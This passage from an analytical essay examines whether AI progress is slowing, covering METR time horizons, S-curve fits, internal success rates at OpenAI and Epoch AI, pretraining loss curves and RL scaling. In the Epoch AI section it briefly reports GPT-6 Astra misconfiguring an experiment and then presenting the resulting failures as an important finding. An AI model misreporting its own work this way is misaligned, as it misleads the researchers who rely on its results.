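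### Could this be the start of an S-curve?

Exponential growth has to end at some point, and the usual alternative is an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the most direct challenge to METR's trend. It fits an S-curve to METR's data and concludes that a plateau soon is at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

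The simplest version is the logistic curve again, with the time horizon h now depending on the date t:

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and the horizon is half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it is negligible, and the formula reduces to h ≈ L·e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

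With a four-month doubling time, the S-curve is 11% below the matching exponential a year before the inflection point, 50% below at the inflection point, and 89% below a year later. METR's margin of error for a single model can be more than a factor of two, so the curves are practically indistinguishable until about the inflection point.

The early data also give almost no information about the ceiling. Early on, an S-curve that levels off at 100 hours looks almost the same as one that levels off at 200 hours and bends one doubling time, or four months, later. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, because small differences in the measurements can produce very different ceilings. The same argument applies to the exponential. METR's straight line through the logarithms of the horizons explained 98% of the variation, but an S-curve well short of its inflection would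 look almost as straight.

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to data from 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out, whereas METR had said that an S-curve would put it far in the future. The mean squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

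That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of its actual 4 adds 16 to the total squared error, while predicting 147 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 adds 100. METR fits its line in logarithms, where the GPT-4 error is a full doubling and the GPT-5 error is only a tenth of one. The S-curve could therefore have the lower total error because it follows the last few models closely, even if it was far off on the early ones in proportional terms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to, because there were too few models to hold any back.

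Later measurements contradicted this curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that passes close to that point must have been lower at the inflection, so its ceiling, which is twice its height there, can't be much above four and a half hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR published this result in December 2025, about seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier. Opus 4.5 alone might not have been enough to rule out the curve, since its margin of error was wide and its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was no better than that of older models. The result for Opus 4.6 was much clearer, because even the bottom of its 95% range, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling, and its 80% horizon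 was about an hour.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful version with two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They multiplied the curves because they assumed that reasoning amplifies whatever the base model can do. In this account, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning was taking off, so the combined curve looked like one long exponential. They also proved that the product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve passes its inflection point. The product then levels off, so exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

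They put the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and their forecast diverged from METR's only after about 3 July. This version was hard to test until METR had longer tasks. The November report provides the first good test, and its doubling time of about 3.6 months counts against the forecast, under which growth should have been slowing noticeably by then. The steep rise in ECI that autumn also fits badly with a plateau. Still, five months is a short time to judge a gradual change, and some of the models behind METR's trend came out before the predicted slowdown.

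The paper is more convincing as a warning about extrapolation than as a forecast. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. Some people expect the horizon to eventually grow faster than exponentially. Todd reports a common argument for this view, that an AI system able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage projects lasting months. A commenter on his article replied that junior programmers who handle multi-week tasks well don't automatically become as good as senior ones at running projects that last years.

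The data up to November 2026 rule out a plateau that began in 2025, but a slowdown that began this autumn could easily go unnoticed. If the time horizon were passing its inflection point now, it would be half as long as the exponential trend predicts. With a doubling time of four months, that would look like a four-month delay, which one late release or a few unusually hard tasks could also produce. By November 2027, the horizon would be a ninth as long as the trend predicts, and the slowdown would be obvious.

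## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

AI models can improve more on tests than at real work. Most benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and an answer that a computer can check, whereas paid work often involves finding out what a client wants, dealing with colleagues and judging whether a result is any good. Sceptics argue that test scores have risen faster than the models' usefulness. Until the autumn of 2026 they relied mostly on flaws in the tests, but now they can also cite success rates from inside AI companies.

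Witkin made the earlier version of the case in *Against the METR graph*, drawing largely on METR's own papers. In METR's original suite, few tasks punish a single mistake, none involve other people or AI agents, and all must be scorable by a program. METR rated the tasks for "messiness", and no model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half. The usual reply is that such flaws change the height of METR's curve but not its slope. Witkin answers that the flaws may not affect all tasks equally. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did but save little time on the short ones. If so, the real range of task lengths is narrower and the true doubling time is longer.

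METR (2026) gave similar warnings in a January note. METR pointed out that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see poorly, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. It also explained that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. If they choose well, scores on a new benchmark will rise quickly, even if AI is improving slowly at most other work.

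### OpenAI's record of delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, examines real jobs that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

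The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed, whereas METR paid people to do most of its tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method used for the November figures. In that version, an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and, from its chart of success rates, any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

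AI agents' results depend heavily on human help. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. In October, agents working without help still failed about two thirds of tasks of that length.

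Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

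Agents can still be very useful even when they fail half the time, if researchers can spot the failures with little effort. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the exact figure means little, but people who found the agents' work nearly worthless are unlikely to have answered that way.

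### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam compares the companies' internal results with the time horizons implied by benchmarks, which he takes from ECI scores. Such conversions use models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate horizons for models that have only an ECI score. As a rough guide, if ECI rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. A model 14 points above GPT-5 would then have a 50% horizon eight times as long, or about 18 hours.

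Naam's main comparison uses 80% horizons, because an agent that fails half the time can't be left to work alone. He finds that the horizons converted from ECI are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI's agents achieve in practice, and 41 times as long as the one in similar data from Google. His reconstruction of the frontier on 1 September has a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

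He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The figures of 33 and 133 differ because the lower one comes from matching the companies' data to particular models and the higher one from comparing the data with the frontier, so the difference between them is not evidence that the gap is widening.

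In an addendum, Naam considers the objections that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible.

The objection to ECI is partly justified. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour in February. If that doubled every four months, it would have reached a little over three hours by September. Unless newer models improved much faster than that, 26.7 hours is about eight times too long even as a benchmark result. Correcting it would reduce the 133-fold gap to about 16-fold. Uneven abilities add a smaller error. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Converting the overall score would overstate its horizon on software tasks by only about a third.

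Anthropic's lead probably explains very little of the 33-fold gap. A gap that size is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at METR's rate, but in November OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's on ECI.

Impossible tasks could matter a great deal because they shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Most of METR's tasks are known to be possible, since at least one person has completed each of them, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours on tasks that can be done. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the logistic curve with β equal to 1, its 80% horizon falls to one hour and its 50% horizon to about 11 hours. If just over 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone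 would produce a 33-fold gap between the two horizons. At 20% or more, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share. In September, OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many vague requests, but an impossible task could still count as a failure. OpenAI could measure the share by having experienced researchers review a random sample of failures.

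The estimates of how long a task takes a human also differ. Witkin reports that on tasks from METR's own codebase, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the system, OpenAI might count a job as an hour or less when METR would count it as five. The agent would then seem to have a much shorter horizon at work than in the test, even if it performed equally well in both.

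These effects multiply, so together they could explain all of a 33-fold gap, although nobody has the data to show this. Naam's ratios are therefore weak evidence of how much worse AI performs at work than on tests. OpenAI's finding that its agents fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks is better evidence, because it requires no conversion.

### How fast the success rates are rising

Performance on benchmarks and on real work can both improve rapidly even when the gap between them is large. In OpenAI's data, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But a success rate can't double again once it has passed 50%, so comparing this rise with METR's trend requires converting it into a time horizon.

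If each band is treated as a single task length, about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other, a logistic curve through both success rates gives the following rough horizons.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

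On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Naam could therefore be right that the gap is widening at 80%, and his critics could also be right that agents are improving quickly. The two results differ because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. One possible explanation is that agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing access or unclear instructions. The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones because they depend on extending the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes, far shorter than those in either band.

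Changes in what researchers delegate could also have produced part of the rise. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, a researcher who delegates equal numbers of each will see a 52% success rate. If the researcher switches to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift may have happened, because OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would have pulled success rates down. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

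Holding the mix of tasks at its March proportions would remove part of the problem. A better method would be to give each new generation of agents the same random sample of March tasks, with the code restored to its March state. People who knew the code would also need to do some of the tasks, so that the horizons were based on measured times. If the October agents still did much better on the March tasks, the improvement would be due to the agents. Three or four such rounds would give a rate of improvement that researchers could compare with METR's.

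The Remote Labor Index comes closer to this because it repeatedly tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The Decoder reports that the two results were eight months apart. Part of the gain came from better tools, such as control of graphical programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. That makes the result less useful for measuring models alone, but employers would presumably use such tools too.

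These projects are still simpler than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

A harder test, AA-Briefcase, uses projects that would take weeks and scatters the necessary information over thousands of emails, messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. That score could rise quickly, because small gains in reliability compound across a project's requirements, as they do across the steps of METR's longer tasks. With 20 independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from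 84% to 95% would raise the share of completed projects from 3% to 36%. The amount of useful work models can complete can therefore lag behind steady gains in reliability for a long time and then catch up quickly.

### Tasks that call for judgment

Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If progress depends on quick checking, AI could become extremely good at some tasks while improving slowly at others that research and ordinary jobs also require.

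Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

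Both results show that models are weak at these tasks, but not how quickly they are improving. A score of zero is especially uninformative because, like a score on a saturated benchmark, it can stay the same while models improve. This year's designs could be much better than last year's and still not be good enough to use.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. His best example is a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, which measures how closely models' scores for each argument match those of experts. The models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 couldn't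 complete any of them in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. His evidence is strongest for judging work that someone else has produced. When a model scores an argument, researchers can compare its score with an expert's, so the task is partly checkable. METR's design task requires a model to come up with something worth doing, and there is no comparable trend for that yet.

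### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

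Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean AI had come 65% of the way to automating the work, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human reviewer would have had to spot the mistake, work out its cause and have the experiment repeated. In general, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

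Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models available by 17 November. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on ECI. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

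If the October and November tests are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% while OpenAI's did not change. Yet both companies' new models had higher ECI scores than the ones they replaced. A rise on a general index can therefore come with a large improvement in one organisation's work or with none.

This doesn't make Fable 5.2 the better worker in every field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, finance, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software engineering. Different employers could reasonably disagree about which model had improved more.

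Epoch AI's scores can also understate how fast AI is improving. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but it also holds down the average score just as AI becomes more useful. Epoch AI had earlier suggested choosing a set of real work tasks and regularly measuring AI's improvement on them, and a test used that way should keep the mastered tasks.

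Evidence from real work gives little support to the idea that AI progress slowed in 2026. Models do much worse at real work than their time horizons would suggest if read literally, but where researchers have repeated a measurement, success has usually risen quickly. The evidence for rapid progress is weakest for deciding what is worth doing and for working reliably without supervision. How much these weaknesses extend a safety timeline depends on the danger. An AI system that can try many times to break into a computer network may need to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is the 50% horizon or an even less demanding one. A system that ran a research programme alone for months would need judgment and reliability that current agents lack.

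## Whether the sources of progress are running out

Companies improve frontier models by pretraining better base models, adding more RL, allowing more inference compute and buying more chips for all three. AI systems now also do some of the research. A shortage in one source of progress need not slow the whole if another makes up for it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, yet capability rose faster than before. So it matters which sources can still grow, and how long a shortage in each would take to affect the models.

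### How computation lowers the loss

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation. On a graph with logarithmic axes, *Scaling Laws* explains, the relation is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. A straight line on such a graph is a power law:

L = A·C^(−α).

L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, A is a constant, and α sets how steeply the loss falls. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computation would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.89, then to 0.79 and 0.71 with two further tenfold increases. Each step is slightly smaller than the last and takes ten times as much computation. Because the loss falls so regularly, developers can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict a large model's loss before committing a year of computing time to training it.

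Under this formula, the loss can keep falling, but each further reduction takes far more resources. Fuller versions add a constant for the part of a text that nobody could predict, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a name, and the loss would level off as it neared that constant.

Developers can also reach a lower loss with the same amount of computation by improving their methods or their data. A technique that reaches the same loss with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. A period when the loss stops falling is therefore hard to interpret, because the company could have lacked chips, lacked ideas, or chosen to use its computation for something else.

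### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess at all this for the leading companies. Then Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, measured on the company's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

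Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of that post, has the fullest set of numbers. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| OpenAI model, by release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
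|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Caputo (January 2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". This was about right as a description of OpenAI's models at the time, but wrong as a prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a renewed fall in loss starting with GPT-5.3. Even during the flat years, the larger GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than models released around the same time, so extra scale still helped. Raschka maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was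 merely boring, and he takes the new curve as confirmation.

The size of the speed-up is less certain. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 released models. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Their best estimate is sevenfold, but 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four- to tenfold.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The company has long trusted this test. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation with that model's developers, one developer calls the internal codebase "a very good held out", because they know no model has trained on it. But unseen code can still favour newer models. If OpenAI's programmers wrote much of the codebase recently, it will use tools that didn't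 exist when the company trained GPT-4.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model's errors on a piece of code add up to 36. If the old tokenizer cuts the code into 40 tokens, the average loss is 0.90, but if the new one cuts it into 36 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, although the model predicts the code equally well. The switch could have hidden some real improvement in 2024, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

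### Catching up or speeding up?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a less dramatic explanation of the kink. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime for a few larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for these runs, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's biggest runs take three to four months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

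gw's account is specific to OpenAI, so Anthropic's curve provides a rough check on it. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not the losses themselves, because each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.279 in June 2024, Claude Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 0.237 in November 2026. Epoch AI dates the Fable 5.2 release to 9 November, though 机器之心 puts it in September. The loss therefore fell by about 9% a year between the first two models, 6% between the next two and 9% between the last two. OpenAI's rate of decline, calculated the same way, rose from about 2% a year to nearly 20%.

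Anthropic's released models improved faster in 2026 than in the preceding two years, but no faster than in 2023. This supports gw's view that much of OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up reflects how slowly its models had been improving before. From GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to November 2026, about two and a half years, the losses of the two companies' models fell by almost the same proportion, 16% and 15%.

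Three unreleased Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts complicate this. Their losses were 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The August model's loss was already within 0.001 of that of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's loss fell by more than 5% in three months, as steeply as OpenAI's, and Anthropic wasn't recovering from a comparable history of failed runs. But three points over three months can't establish a trend.

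The two readings imply very different dates. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would get there in February or March 2027 at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, or between spring 2028 and spring 2029 at the earlier rate of 0.022. If gw is right, the recent rate will last only until OpenAI has used up its backlog, and the true date will fall between these two estimates. Pachocki thinks another avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

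### Whether the text is running out

According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the Stanford panel's 12 experts credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years but say that pretraining now lacks new, high-quality data.

The worry is reasonable, because data seems to have mattered more than anything else that researchers changed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times as much computation. Switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much computation. The two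 improvements were nearly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

In 2019 the public collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers were drawing on scrapes of the whole internet and training separate programs to pick out the most useful pages. They can't do that again on the same scale, because there is only one internet and filtering it more strictly leaves less text. A developer then has to show the model the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

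The demand for text also keeps growing. In the standard recipe, developers enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires about ten times as much text. Companies instead train a smaller model on even more text than the recipe suggests, up to 100 times as much by Patel and Han's figures, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

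There are two reasons not to read this as a forecast of a stall. Patel and Han trained only tiny models, using at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and a frontier model may use millions of times more. A large model has enough spare capacity to absorb mediocre text without harm, so careful selection may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data (text that AI models write for training other models), which all the leading companies use. There may be no shortage if synthetic data can replace new human writing. Otherwise, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think a stall will happen.

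The 2026 loss curves are the best evidence that the shortage hasn't arrived. The Stanford panel published its warning on 10 November, and within four weeks both companies had shown their losses falling at least as fast as before. They may be using up the last good text, but then further reductions should be getting harder to achieve, and neither curve shows that. A company would notice the problem first, when a large model's loss came out higher than predicted from its small models. Outsiders would probably learn of it some months later from a disappointing release.

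The panel's other point, that computation for frontier models costs too much, seems at odds with what Anthropic disclosed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan thinks that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He even considers it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, although it would still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms and smaller models. It may have been right about that but wrong to describe it as scaling reaching its limits, because the switch has not slowed progress so far.

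### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. That 15.5-point gap would be more than a year's progress at the public index's usual pace of 14 points a year, and pretraining explains none of it. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

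The gain from GPT-4o to o1 had two possible sources. OpenAI trained o1 with far more RL and let it reason at length before answering. Ord argues that RL is very inefficient and that most of the recent gains came from the extra inference compute.

RL is inefficient because each attempt teaches the model little. A passage of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 corrections in pretraining, but often only a single pass or fail in RL. That result carries one bit of information if both outcomes were equally likely, but an average of only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. As companies move on to longer tasks, the same amount of learning takes more and more computation, because each attempt uses more of it and still ends in a single result.

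If Ord is right that inference compute produced most of the gains, progress would slow as soon as customers refused to pay for even longer answers or the chips needed to produce them ran short.

Ryan Greenblatt disputes Ord's conclusion, and the gains from RL are hard to separate from the gains from longer reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 40% of a set of problems. Longer reasoning alone raises this to only 45%, because the model rambles without RL training. RL alone raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 80%. RL then gets credit for 10 of the 40 points gained if it is added first, but 35 if it is added second. Most of the gain comes from the combination, since RL teaches the model to use the extra tokens well. Ord's account of the costs can still be correct, but it doesn't follow that RL contributed little.

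In the 2026 data, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arose because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A new model could then start from a much stronger base but gain less from long reasoning than its predecessors did. METR presented this in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

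In the table above, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither is a reasoning model. At that rate, the further drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, before counting any additional RL, but the actual difference is 27. Some of the shortfall may come from the testing, because Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in their public configurations. But a given drop in loss clearly doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability, so OpenAI's steep curve doesn't prove that its models are improving seven times faster. This inconsistency is also one of the objections to using loss as a basis for limits on development.

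### Why the fast rate might be temporary

A more general argument is that RL gave progress a boost that cannot last. Companies began with very little RL, so they could multiply it many times without buying many more chips. Once RL takes up a large share of all training computation, it can grow only as fast as the total.

Suppose a company quadruples its total training computation every year, raises RL's share of it from 1% to 50% over two years, and then holds that share constant.

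| | Start | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training computation | 100 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| RL | 1 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Pretraining | 99 | 800 | 3,200 |

In the first two years, RL grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year, and in the third it grows fourfold. If every tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount of capability, as a rough power law would suggest, RL's yearly contribution falls by nearly 60%. The company can't repeat this growth by shifting more of its budget to RL, because even giving RL the entire budget would only double it again.

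Overall progress would slow by less than that. While RL takes a growing share of the budget, pretraining grows only 2.8-fold a year. Once the shares settle, pretraining grows fourfold a year again, which makes up for part of the loss.

OpenAI's history looks much like the first half of this example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training, the stage that includes RL, on a smaller model. That made sense while multiplying RL took little compute. The fall in loss from early 2026 is what one would expect if OpenAI had then returned to pretraining as well.

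People who made this argument early in 2026 expected a slowdown that year or the next, with the time horizon's doubling time returning to about seven months. The slowdown hadn't happened by November, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which only RL was keeping progress fast. Gains from RL could still have slowed, with better pretraining making up for it. In that case, overall progress would slow only when the pretraining gains also faded.

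The companies got the boost at different times, which may also have hidden its end. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) separates the capabilities index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still running. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't accelerate until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. Commentators have credited Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests it may simply be the gain from large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic a year later.

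If so, the frontier stayed on its fast trend partly because a second company took the lead with a boost of its own. That can't continue indefinitely, because only a few companies are close enough to the frontier to do the same. However, the doubled rate at OpenAI has lasted for two years with little sign of fading, and a boost that came purely from raising RL's share should have weakened noticeably in that time. Outsiders can't check this properly without knowing RL's current share of training computation. If that share is still 10%, the boost can continue for some time, but if it is 50%, the boost is nearly over.

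If gains from RL were running out, it would show up sooner than a similar problem in pretraining, because companies update the later stages of training every few months and often release the result as a minor version. The likely sign would be a series of minor versions built on the same base model, each improving less than the last.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

An increase in model size could explain why Anthropic's index jumped when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Such an increase raises capability once, and progress then continues at the old rate.

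Anthropic's losses partly fit this explanation. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250, as did Claude Fable 5 in June, and Fable 5.1 in August had 0.248. Pretraining therefore contributed almost nothing new to the released models for four months, as one would expect after a single large step.

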